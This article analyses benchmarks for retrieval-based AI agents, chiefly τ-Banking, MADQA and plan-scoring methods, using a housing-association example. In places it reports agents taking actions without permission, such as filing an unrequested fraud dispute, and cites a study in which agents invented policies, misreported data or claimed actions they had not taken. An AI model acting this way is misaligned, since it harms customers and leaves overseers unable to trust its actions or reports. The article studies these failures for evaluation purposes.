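Perfect search would add about 15 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score, but about 60% of its runs failed even with the gold documents. One reason is that tasks give no partial credit, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right would finish only 35% of its tasks. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), a separate study on the same tasks, also found that every agent did much worse with embedding search than with gold documents.

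### Why recall belongs to the agent and the retriever together

Document recall here counts the gold documents the agent receives at any point in the run, much as *BrowseComp-Plus* counted its supporting documents. The next table shows six agents using the same dense retriever, which returned ten documents per search.

| Agent | Document recall | Searches per task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
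| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.1% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 9.2 | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 14.0 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.6% | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 43.4% | 18.1 | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 28.2% | 4.3 | 8.2% |

The index and the documents were the same in every row, but recall ranged from 28% to 57%. The agents differed in the queries they wrote, how often they searched and when they stopped. Search frequency does not fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 with high reasoning searched twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 but found less.

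Changing the retriever affected recall far less. No agent's recall varied by more than 5 points across two dense retrievers and BM25. Saying that this retriever "has 57% recall" would therefore be misleading, and a team that changes its language model has to measure recall again. Shi and colleagues expect the retriever to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

Low recall can also result from failing the task. If the agent in the lost-wallet conversation had mishandled the first request and the customer had left, the agent would never have needed the document about the 48-hour wait, but that document would still count as missed.

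As in *BrowseComp-Plus*, the agent with the highest recall was not the most successful. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning succeeded in more runs than any other agent in the table, but it had the second-lowest recall.

### pass^k and repeated attempts

A success rate of 39.7% could mean that every task has about a 40% chance of success, or that the agent always completes some tasks and never completes the rest. Shi and colleagues use pass^k to tell these apart. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If task *i* succeeded in *c<sub>i</sub>* of *n* runs, the usual estimate is

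$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A task that succeeds in three of four runs has a pass^k of 3/4 at *k* = 1, 1/2 at *k* = 2, 1/4 at *k* = 3 and 0 at *k* = 4. In contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with *k* while pass^k falls.

With gold documents, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 39.7% at *k* = 1 to 26.8% at *k* = 4. If every task had the same chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.397<sup>4</sup>, or 2.5%. The four published values, from pass^1 to pass^4, are enough to work out how many tasks succeeded how often:

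| Successful runs out of 4 | Tasks | Expected if every task had a 39.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 13 |
| 1 | 12 | 34 |
| 2 | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 26 | 2 |

Success is concentrated in particular tasks. The agent completed 26 tasks every time and never completed 43 others, so trying again would rarely help a customer with one of those 43. A bank could give the agent only the kinds of request it completes reliably.

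The agent completed the other 28 tasks in some runs but not all, so two customers with the same problem could get different results. Showing only the best of four runs for each task would suggest that the agent can handle 54 tasks, more than twice as many as it completed every time.

Four runs are still too few to classify a single task with confidence. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task fails all four runs 41% of the time, and an agent with a 90% chance succeeds in all four only 66% of the time.

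The choice of *k* can change which system looks best. GPT-5.2 had its highest pass^1 with the terminal, at 25.5%, and its pass^4 there was 9.3%. With one of the dense retrievers, its pass^1 was 24.7% but its pass^4 was 13.4%, the highest of any search set-up. The difference in pass^4 between the terminal and this retriever is only four tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses pass^5 as the headline score for a data-analysis benchmark because businesses need the right answer every time.

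Weaker agents can be even more uneven. Tablan and his co-authors found that Mistral Large, searching with BM25, failed 84 of the 97 tasks in all four runs. They then gave the agent a memory, made by their own company, and showed it the verified actions after each failure. It then completed 22 of the 84 at least once. This is a generous test of learning, because the agent repeated the same tasks it had been corrected on. The runs were also no longer independent, so pass^k no longer measured plain repeatability, as Tablan and his co-authors acknowledge.

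### Why the agents failed

Shi and colleagues gave language models the failed runs and the task specifications, had them explain each failure, and grouped the explanations. They describe four groups:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient searches and unfounded assumptions | About 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
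| Products that affect one another | About 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate when another has a higher rate without it |
| Wrong order | About 5% | The agent files a dispute and then requests a credit-limit increase, which the bank rejects while a dispute is pending |
| Too much trust in the customer | About 4% | The customer says that all disputes were approved, and the agent pays the credits although one is still under review |

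These four account for less than half of the failures, so fixing them all would leave most failures in place. The labels also depend on the judgement of the models that wrote the explanations.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update on the benchmark, describes another mistake. Some agents carry out the expected actions and then take others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. Key-fact recall does not measure these extra actions, but they change the final database, so the run fails.

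### Whether the simulated customer plays fair

A simulated customer can spoil a run by giving the wrong date of birth or changing its mind for no reason. To find out how often this happened, Shi and colleagues took two random conversations per task, 194 in all, and had two people with customer-service expertise label every customer message. Only four conversations (about 2%) contained an error that could have stopped a correct agent from succeeding, so such errors explain little of the agents' failure rate.

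The audit's definition of a critical error covers mistakes that hurt the agent but not ones that help it. In one task, the agent should offer to waive a credit card's annual fee, and the script forbids the customer from asking for this. If the customer asked anyway, the agent could pass without having found the policy.

A simulated customer can also follow its script and still not behave like a real person. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their customers do not vary in expertise, and that they do not write in dialect, ungrammatically or ambiguously, as many of the association's tenants would.

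### Scores since March 2026

Sierra's update let each model choose among all the search tools. GPT-5.5 reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. It made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4), and its queries were more precise. Sierra says pass^4 more than doubled from 9.3%, but that earlier score was for searching with the terminal. GPT-5.2 had reached 13.4% with a dense retriever, and pass^4 rose by about half from that score.

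At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, which uses the benchmark's newer name, listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Qwen3.8 Max had to search for documents, yet it scored higher than the 39.7% that the best model reached in March with the gold documents in its prompt.

However, the conditions have changed too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its set-up:

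| | Paper, March 2026 | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 4 | 5 |
| Simulated customer | GPT-5.2, low reasoning | GPT-5.4 Mini, medium reasoning |
| Search | Dense, BM25 or terminal, tested separately | BM25 and grep together |
| Tasks and grader | Original version | Version 1.0.1 |

The version matters because the original grader wrongly scored some runs in which the agent recovered from a mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to the corrected version in August and reported that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. But that index combines many benchmarks, and the same update replaced the graders of three others, so the change in banking scores alone could have been larger. Part of the rise from 25.5% to 51.3% may come from the new conditions, but the rise is large enough that most of it probably comes from better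 models.

The top three models are too close to rank. Each had 485 runs, and the first succeeded in only four more than the third. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. In the March results, it alone gives GPT-5.2's score of 25.5% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

Any higher score a developer publishes for its own model should be reported as that developer's claim until someone repeats it with the same customer, search tools and task version. According to Inspect Evals, its own results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard because it gives the agent different search tools.

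The tasks are public, so they can end up in training data. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its index with one that has a private test set and a wider range of business tasks, but it still runs τ³-Banking on new models.

### What the final state leaves out

In an earlier example, the agent told a tenant to give up their flat before the panel had decided. That instruction would not change the tenancy database, so if the agent had also recorded the repayment plan and booked the inspection, outcome scoring would count the task as a success.

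Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench's older airline and shop tasks. A grader model used the policy and the reference solution to check each conversation for whether the agent had broken a rule, invented a policy, misreported data or claimed to have done something it had not. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained a violation. When those runs no longer counted as successes, pass^4 was between 2% and 24%. The grader was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents under test, though Cao and colleagues also examined 131 cases by hand.

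This rate depends on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. One common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which would not bother the customer.

An evaluator can make some of these steps part of the final state. In τ-Banking, the agent must log that it has checked the customer's identity, so an agent that skips the check leaves a record missing. Explanations need separate scoring. *Bank-World* (2026), a newer benchmark of 50 banking tasks, requires recommendations and messages as well as transactions and records.

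The database also doesn't show how long a task took. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3, although their success rates were less than a point apart. A customer who has lost a wallet would notice the difference, though part of it depends on how fast each company's servers were.

The opposite error is failing a good result because it differs from the target. In one τ-Banking task, a designer wants one business checking account and one savings account. Three accounts of each type meet all her requirements, and only a current promotion determines which ones she should open. An agent that missed the promotion could open two accounts that suit her and still fail. The task writers need such tie-breakers because the grader accepts only one final state.

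The target can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra says in its *τ³-Bench* announcement that it has since corrected wrong expected actions in its older tests. For the banking tasks, two reviewers who had not written them checked every target and worked through at least one valid solution by hand, but they missed the grading errors that were later fixed in version 1.0.1.

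The corpus is synthetic too. Language models turned a structured table of products and rules into articles, which people then edited. Every fact has a known source. Shi and colleagues added interactions between products only where a task needed them. The documents average 279 tokens, far shorter than most policies. An archive that has grown over twenty years contains long documents, duplicates and old rules that nobody has withdrawn, like the association's policy of 24 hours' notice. The benchmark does little to test how an agent handles these.

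## Questions that need a plan

"Planning question" has two meanings, and they need different tests. In the first, the agent must plan its searches because one finding determines what to look for next. "Which contractor inspects the building where the allocations panel meets?" has a one-word answer, but the agent must find the building before it can look up the contractor. In the second, the user asks for a plan. A tenant who wants to know how to report a lost key needs a list of steps, even if a single page contains all of them. The transfer question fits both meanings because the agent needs several searches and the tenant needs the steps in the right order.

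MRR suits neither, because nothing after the first gold document affects it. It doesn't measure whether the search found the other documents, what order the tenant must follow, or whether two documents conflict. Suppose the archive still holds an old arrears procedure that requires three months of payments instead of six. If the transfers policy is the first result, MRR is the same whether the next result is the old procedure or the current one.

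### People and agents searching the same documents

MADQA, whose grader an earlier section described, tests the first kind of planning. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, published in March 2026, presents its 2,250 questions, which professional annotators wrote about 800 PDFs. The PDFs total 18,619 pages and include tax filings, toxicology reports, menus and employee handbooks. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019. No report covers the whole period, so the agent has to find both the 2018 report, which goes back to 2014, and the 2019 report, then add up the figures.

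Only 17.3% of the questions need evidence from more than one page, split about evenly between pages of one document and pages of different documents. For the rest, the agent has to find a single page, which can take several attempts but seldom requires it to use one finding to reach the next.

Agents attempted 500 of the questions, a fifth of which were chosen because at most one of 16 models had solved each. The agents searched with BM25, saw images of the top five pages from each search, and had at most ten turns. People answered the same questions using the same search engine.

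| | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents | Kuiper statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro agent | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 agent | 77.7% | 60.1% | 74.0% | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini agent | 66.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, single search call | 78.6% | 74.1% | 75.0% | – |
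| People given the gold pages | 99.4% | 100% | 98.0% | – |

People and the best agent had the same overall accuracy, but people did much better when the evidence lay on several pages of one document. The interface may explain part of this gap. People could leaf through a document once they had found it, whereas the agent could see another page only by searching for it.

The table also shows mixed results from repeated searching. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate overall as an agent than with Google's file search service, which retrieves and answers in a single call, but the single call did slightly better on questions that need several pages. These groups of questions are small, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5 gained far more from working as an agent. Its accuracy on questions that span several documents was 25.0% with OpenAI's file search service and 74.0% with the agent loop. But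 the two set-ups also used different search tools, so the loop may not account for the whole gain.

Across five models, accuracy on questions about one document was 72.4% when the pages containing the evidence were similar in content and 34.8% when they were very different, though only 23 questions fell in the second group. The number of pages between the two pieces of evidence made almost no difference. The drop in accuracy on dissimilar pages is another reason to distrust test questions generated from similar passages, which leave out the harder cases.

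### How different the successes were

The published counts imply that people and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered the same 360 or so of the 500 questions and both failed on about 33. Of the other 107, people alone solved 54 and the agent alone solved 53. The researchers' conclusion that the two succeed on largely different questions is therefore too strong.

The two groups' successes still overlapped little, given how accurate both groups were. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 143 questions, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43, so models share more weaknesses with each other than with people. Someone who always chose the right group to trust would have answered about 93% of the questions correctly.

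Some of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness. One person who was asked which trousers a dress code did not allow listed the ones it did allow. Another person might have read the question correctly, so a low kappa does not prove that people and agents have different abilities.

### Why the first query looks so much worse for agents

People answered about 50% of the questions correctly on their first query, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent makes up for weak planning with extra searches.

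But the first queries were not so different. People's first queries found the gold document about 80% of the time, and the agent's about 70%. People could then read through the document without another query, while the agent had to search again.

How the researchers counted steps may matter even more. Their published algorithm forces the agent to answer on its last permitted turn, so an agent limited to one turn would have to answer before searching. If they applied the limit this way, the 12% is a score for guessing, and it is close to the 11.2% that six other models averaged when they had to guess without documents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about planning.

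Results under larger step limits are more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with up to three steps, but Gemini overtook it when they were allowed more. A team whose users won't wait for ten searches should compare agents at the limit it plans to set.

### Effort calibration and the Kuiper statistic

An agent that searches ten times and then gives a wrong answer has wasted the user's time as well as misleading them. MADQA measures how accuracy changes with effort by using a cumulative-difference curve. An evaluator sorts the questions from fewest steps to most, then goes down the list adding up how far each result is from the agent's average accuracy. With *y<sub>j</sub>* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ȳ* for the average,

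$$D_0 = 0, \qquad D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - \bar{y}), \qquad K = \max_k D_k - \min_k D_k$$

*K* is the Kuiper statistic, the distance between the highest and lowest points of the curve. Suppose two agents each answer six of eight questions correctly, so a right answer adds 0.25 and a wrong one subtracts 0.75:

| Searches used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
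| Agent A | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| *D* for A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agent B | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| *D* for B | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

Agent A's curve runs from 0 to 1.50, so its *K* is 1.50. Agent B's runs from −0.25 to 0.50, giving 0.75.

By MADQA's standard, B is better calibrated because its accuracy depends less on how long it searches. But A may be easier to manage, because its developers could stop it after six searches without losing a right answer, or pass every longer search to a person. B's long searches sometimes succeed, so stopping it at the same point would lose a correct answer. A high *K* can mean that an agent wastes effort, but it can also mean that hard questions take longer and are answered wrongly more often. This is true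 of people too. They were right on 86% of the questions they answered in under a minute and 68% of those that took more than ten minutes.

*K* is measured in questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's 25.8 means that some unbroken stretch of its sorted list has about 26 more or fewer right answers than its average accuracy predicts. If effort and accuracy were unrelated, chance would still give a *K* of about 11 on 500 questions at 82% accuracy. The people's 14.6 is not far above that, but GPT-5 Mini's 73.2 is far more than chance would produce. *K* grows with the number of questions, so values from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

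### Whether search is the main bottleneck

The MADQA researchers also argue that retrieval, not reasoning, limits agents' accuracy. Their evidence is that the best agent scored 82.2%, while people given the gold pages scored 99.4%. Testing the claim requires the scores of agents given those pages, which the main results don't include. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60% of its banking tasks even with the gold documents, so we can't assume that an agent would match people here.

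The paper's own analysis of errors points the other way for strong models. It sorts each wrong answer by what the agent cited. Across 17 agents and 3,273 errors, the results were:

| Type of error | What the agent cited | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | No gold document | 35.7% |
| Navigation | A gold document, but no gold page | 23.0% |
| Comprehension | At least one gold page | 28.8% |
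| No answer | Nothing | 12.6% |

Weaker agents mostly gave up or found the wrong document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the right document for only 4.0% of all questions, but for 8.6% it cited a gold page and still answered incorrectly. According to the researchers' analysis, retrieval is largely solved for the top systems.

These categories are imperfect. If a question needs two pages and the agent finds only one, the failure counts as a comprehension error, even though the search missed half the evidence. That would exaggerate comprehension errors on the questions that need planning. Citations also may not match what the agent read, because it can read the right page and cite a different one.

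People made more than half of their errors after they had found a gold page, yet almost all of their errors disappeared when they received the gold pages directly. Reading only the right pages seems to have prevented misreadings as well as failed searches. The same may be true of agents, in which case better search would fix some errors that look like poor comprehension. Running the agents on the gold pages would show how many of their errors are of this kind.

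### Testing single steps

Running a whole agent is slow, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test the steps separately in *RAGCap-Bench*, using 255 multiple-choice questions on planning, extracting evidence, reasoning from evidence and handling unreliable sources. They estimate this is about 50 times faster than running one of the models through a full agent workflow on a benchmark of similar size.

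The planning items are either convergent, where the agent picks the step that best narrows the search, or divergent, where it picks steps that widen the search so that nothing important is missed. On the transfer question, a convergent item might show the agent the transfers policy and ask whether to look next for the terms of repayment agreements or for a list of vacant flats. The correct options come from human strategies and from agent runs that reached the right answer. Language models wrote the wrong options to contain common mistakes, such as dropping one of the question's constraints. Three specialists then settled the answer key.

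GPT-5.5 chose exactly the right options on 62.8% of the convergent items and 96.0% of the divergent ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 96.0% on the divergent items but only 43.1% on the convergent ones, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 58.8%. The published percentages imply 51 convergent items, so the gap between the two Gemini models is eight items. The gap may reflect the settings, since Lin and colleagues class Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "fast-thinking" model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a "slow-thinking" one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, may also have sometimes chosen a good plan that the answer key marks as wrong.

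A separate test of planning is useful only if it predicts whether agents get their final answers right. Lin and colleagues first compared three Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that those with higher scores on the items also answered more questions correctly as agents. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so they repeated the comparison with four models of about the same size:

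| Model | Exact match on the items | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.0% | 18.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.2% | 20.0% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, but unrelated scores would match like this one time in 24. The first model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its low scores were predictable, and the other three would match by chance one time in six. All four also belong to one developer's model family. Planning and reasoning scores correlated most strongly with final answers, and evidence extraction less strongly, but a correlation across so few models can't show that training an agent to plan better would improve its answers. Picking the best of several written plans may also be easier than writing one.

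Two agents can reach similar accuracy with different strengths. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 1,011 questions about scientific papers that cite one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within a point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet combined it better. Separate scores for each step could help developers decide what to improve in each model, but would not help a buyer who only wants to know which model is right more often.

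### Labels for every step

*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) labels the steps within each question and builds long questions out of short ones. A language model first writes a question about one Wikipedia article, such as what type of church a town in Victoria had by 1857. The answer is Wesleyan, so the next question is which theological view Wesleyans hold. Merging the two gives a question that needs two steps, or hops, and the process can continue up to four hops. People checked all 1,305 questions.

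Accuracy falls steeply as the chain of steps gets longer. When each step depended on the one before, GPT-5 exactly matched the reference answer on 48.4% of the two-hop questions and 22.6% of the four-hop ones. Exact match is a strict measure, and a grader model accepted 39.3% of the four-hop answers. The decline was large by either measure.

Each long question has shorter versions, so an evaluator can see how many steps of the chain an agent can complete. An agent that solves the two-hop version but fails the three-hop one probably has trouble with the third step. This evidence is indirect because the agent answers the shorter question in a separate run and may take a different route.

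You and colleagues also found that, on the four-hop questions with dependent steps, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 steps when it was right but only 2.8 when it was wrong, so it seems to have stopped too early. Of the 13 models, eight took more steps on their wrong answers and five took fewer.

They conclude that success depends on using a number of steps that fits the question. But failure may cause the extra steps rather than result from them, because an agent that is failing to find the answer will keep searching. Stopping GPT-5 after four steps would not necessarily have produced the right answer.

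One of their examples shows how an early mistake spreads. A question about a college football player's "sixth career game-winner" asks for the professional team he faced that day. The agent included the sixth game-winner in its search for the player, then invented a step to find the first professional team he had faced. Its later searches for the team's city and trading area were sensible, but they were about the wrong team.

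Reading a trajectory like this can suggest where the problem began but can't prove it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that a suspicious step may not have caused the wrong answer, so its benchmark inserts a known fault at a chosen step and records what follows. The housing association could do something similar by replacing the result of the agent's second search with the correct document and rerunning the remaining steps several times. If the answer is then right in most runs, the second search was probably the cause.

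### Scoring a plan that the tenant will follow

For the second kind of planning question, the agent's answer is the plan. An earlier section used a list of key facts to score one such answer, but the order of the steps did not affect the score. Staff can correct this by recording, for each test question, the required steps, which steps must come before others, the conditions that change the plan, and the documents that support each step.

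Suppose the association's rules require five steps:

- **A:** agree a repayment plan
- **K:** keep to it for six months
- **I:** pass an inspection of the present flat
- **P:** get the panel's approval
- **M:** move out of the present flat

A must come before K. Both K and I must come before P, and P must come before M. The inspection can happen any time before the panel decides, so the rules don't fix its order relative to A or K. This is a partial order, meaning that only some pairs of steps have a fixed order. Of the ten pairs, eight are fixed, including indirect ones such as A before M.

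As in τ-Banking, a single reference sequence would be unfair, here to a plan that puts the inspection first. Write *C* for the set of fixed pairs. The order score counts only pairs for which the plan includes both steps, so that a missing step does not lose marks twice:

$$\text{Order} = \frac{\text{pairs in } C \text{ that the plan includes in the right order}}{\text{pairs in } C \text{ that the plan includes}}$$

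The rules also contain two conditions. If the tenant misses a payment, the six months start again, and if the flat fails its inspection, the tenant must arrange repairs before a second one. Now take three plans:

1. "Agree a repayment plan and keep to it for six months. Have your flat inspected during that time. Once the panel approves your transfer, move out." The plan also states both conditions.
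2. "Agree a repayment plan and keep to it for six months. Then apply to the panel, and give up your present flat when you apply."
3. "Get the panel's approval. Then agree a repayment plan, keep to it for six months, pass the inspection and move out. You will also need a letter from a neighbour."

| | Required steps | Pairs in order | Conditions | Steps with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
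| Plan 2 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Plan 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 6 |

Plan 3 would get full marks for key facts, but its first step is impossible for a tenant who has not yet kept up six months of payments. The order score reflects this error, and the last column flags the neighbour's letter, which no document requires.

Plan 2 repeats the earlier answer's dangerous advice, but it gets a better order score than Plan 3 (0.83 against 0.63) because it breaks only one pair, P before M. Staff should mark such pairs as critical and fail any plan that breaks one.

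The conditions need their own test questions. The association could ask the transfer question again as a tenant with no arrears. The correct plan then leaves out A and K, and an agent that still lists all five steps has found the right documents but hasn't applied them to the person asking.

A grader model can match the agent's sentences to the listed steps, and a program can then check the pairs. The grader has to record the order in which the steps should happen, which may differ from the order in which the text mentions them. For example, "Apply to the panel, but only after you have passed the inspection" gives the right order even though it mentions the panel first.

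A partial order can also describe the searches. Xu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Meets Query Planning*, turn a complex question into a graph of small queries, run the independent ones at the same time, and run the others only after getting the results they depend on. They use the graph only to answer questions, but an evaluator could use one to score an agent's trajectory. Searching for the panel's contractor before finding the panel's building would then be an error, while independent searches could come in any order.

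### Rubrics for research reports

Benchmarks for research agents, which write long reports from many sources, also have to score answers with many parts. DeepResearch Bench has 100 expert-designed tasks in 22 fields. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark's main method compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows the instructions.

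Experts wrote the tasks but seem to have had a smaller role in the scoring. *DEER* (2025) describes the criteria as generated by a language model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* calls the reference reports expert work, but the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) attributes what appear to be the same reports to Gemini's research agent, which produced them in April 2025. If so, a high score shows only that a grader preferred the report to an older machine-written one, and an expert might still find it incorrect.

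Later benchmarks use more specific criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 criteria written by experts for just over 100 tasks, and nine experts graded 303 responses to check its grader models. Another benchmark, described in the LongCat report, took its 9,430 criteria from investigative articles, a process that required more than 400 hours of expert review. *RubricAtlas* (2026) looks for requirements that recur in expert reports of the same type and checks whether an agent's report meets them. It keeps completeness separate from the validity of the report's arguments, because its general rules for judging arguments need more testing.

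*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) organizes its criteria into trees. A program builds the trees from related facts in Wikipedia and turns each relation into a criterion, for a total of 44,102 across 144 tasks. Breadth measures how many of the main branches a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report with a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.4 would get √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.57, slightly less than the plain average of 0.6. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%.

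These methods suit reports better than instructions. A report can discuss the causes of rent arrears in almost any order, but instructions for a tenant who wants to move must put the panel's agreement before the move. An expert rubric could include criteria for order, but its author would have to think of every important pair of steps separately. Deriving the pairs from a partial order makes it harder to forget one. However, rubrics can reward insight and clear writing, which the four-part plan score leaves out.

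### Valid plans and evidence that nobody listed

A partial order allows the same steps in different orders, but a workable plan may also use different steps. A tenant who can pay off the arrears at once may not need a repayment plan. Staff can list this as an alternative to A and K, but they may not think of every alternative. So when a plan scores badly, someone who knows the rules should check whether it would work before counting it as a failure. If it would, they should add the new route to the answer key.

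The evidence labels are also incomplete. MADQA's annotators recorded the smallest set of pages needed for each answer. When a fact appeared more than once, they noted only the most plausible or first occurrence, so an agent that cites another copy gets no credit for that page. After testing models and people, the researchers corrected or extended the reference answers to a small share of the questions, mostly by adding optional context. An old housing archive with many duplicates would need much more of this work.

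Scoring the path can also penalise a good shortcut. Suppose a housing officer has written a leaflet that correctly explains the whole transfer process. An agent that finds it with its first search can answer at once, but a scorer that requires four documents and at least three searches would mark it down. You et al. checked that each of their questions becomes unanswerable when any one of its supporting documents is missing. This rules out shortcuts within the chosen documents, but another Wikipedia article could still connect the first fact to the last.

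A plan can also satisfy every written rule and still fail in practice. Inspectors may be booked up for two months, or the panel may rarely have large flats to offer, and neither fact may be in the archive. The association would find out only after tenants had followed the plan. Even then, a refusal wouldn't prove the plan was bad, since a perfectly prepared application can fail when no flat is free.

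### The case for scoring outcomes alone

Given these problems, an evaluator might ignore the path and score only the result. The tenant wants a flat and doesn't care how many searches the agent made. Step labels also take a lot of work to write, and they favour the route their author had in mind. If developers train an agent to match those labels, it may learn to open four documents when one would do. Path scores can then mislead as MRR can, by rewarding something that usually accompanies a good answer instead of the answer itself.

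For questions that only need planned searches, this argument is convincing. The answer is short and easy to check, so accuracy should decide which agent is better, alongside cost and speed. Trajectories are still worth keeping because they can help explain why answers were wrong. They can also show when the agent guessed a right answer, which matters in MADQA because models got about one question in nine right without seeing any documents.

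The argument is weaker when the answer is a plan. The result of a transfer takes at least six months and depends on the panel and the tenant as well as the agent. An evaluator who waits for real outcomes would not learn that Plan 2 is dangerous until someone had lost a home. Evaluators have to check the content of the plan first, including the order of its steps.

A simulation could bring the two approaches closer together. Like the simulated bank in τ-Banking, a copy of the tenancy database could enforce the association's rules while a program carries out the agent's plan step by step. The simulation would reject Plan 3 at the first step and accept any sequence the rules allow, including routes staff had not listed. But it would enforce only the rules someone had written into it, so a plan that depends on an inspection next week would pass even if the inspectors were busy until spring.

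## Questions that should go to a person

Suppose the housing association's emergency page tells tenants who smell gas to open the windows and leave, and requires the duty officer to take over every report immediately. An agent could repeat the advice exactly, cite the page, and get full marks for correctness and support. But if it doesn't alert the officer, it has still failed, because nobody at the association knows about the leak.

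Here the agent has the correct answer but must still hand the question to a person. A test that only checks whether agents hand over questions they can't answer confidently would miss this case.

### How escalation differs from abstention, clarification and refusal

| Response | Example | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "The archive does not cover solar panels on balconies" | Nobody, unless the tenant asks elsewhere |
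| Clarifying question | "Do you mean notice to move out, or to cancel an inspection?" | The tenant |
| Refusal | "I cannot tell you how much rent your neighbour owes" | Nobody |
| Escalation | "I have passed this to the duty officer, who will ring you now" | A member of staff |

An agent can combine abstaining with escalating to a person. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, an agent first declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies. A coordinating program then opens an escalation to the right person. The two steps are recorded separately, so an evaluator can find the cases in which the agent stopped but nobody took over.

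There are three grounds for escalation:

- **The agent is likely to be wrong.** It has found two of the four transfer documents and cannot find the rest.
- **A rule requires a person.** The gas question belongs here.
- **Only a person has the missing information or authority.** A tenant asks the panel to overlook arrears because of an illness, and only the panel's chair can agree to that.

An agent needs a different ability for each: estimating its own accuracy, finding the rule, or noticing what the documents leave out.

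### The threshold for handing over

When the agent might be wrong, the decision depends on two costs. Write *c<sub>l</sub>* for the cost of a person's time, *c<sub>w</sub>* for the cost of a wrong answer, and *p* for the probability that the agent's answer is right. Handing over always costs *c<sub>l</sub>*. Answering costs nothing if the answer is right and *c<sub>w</sub>* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*c<sub>w</sub>*. The agent should hand over when

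$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

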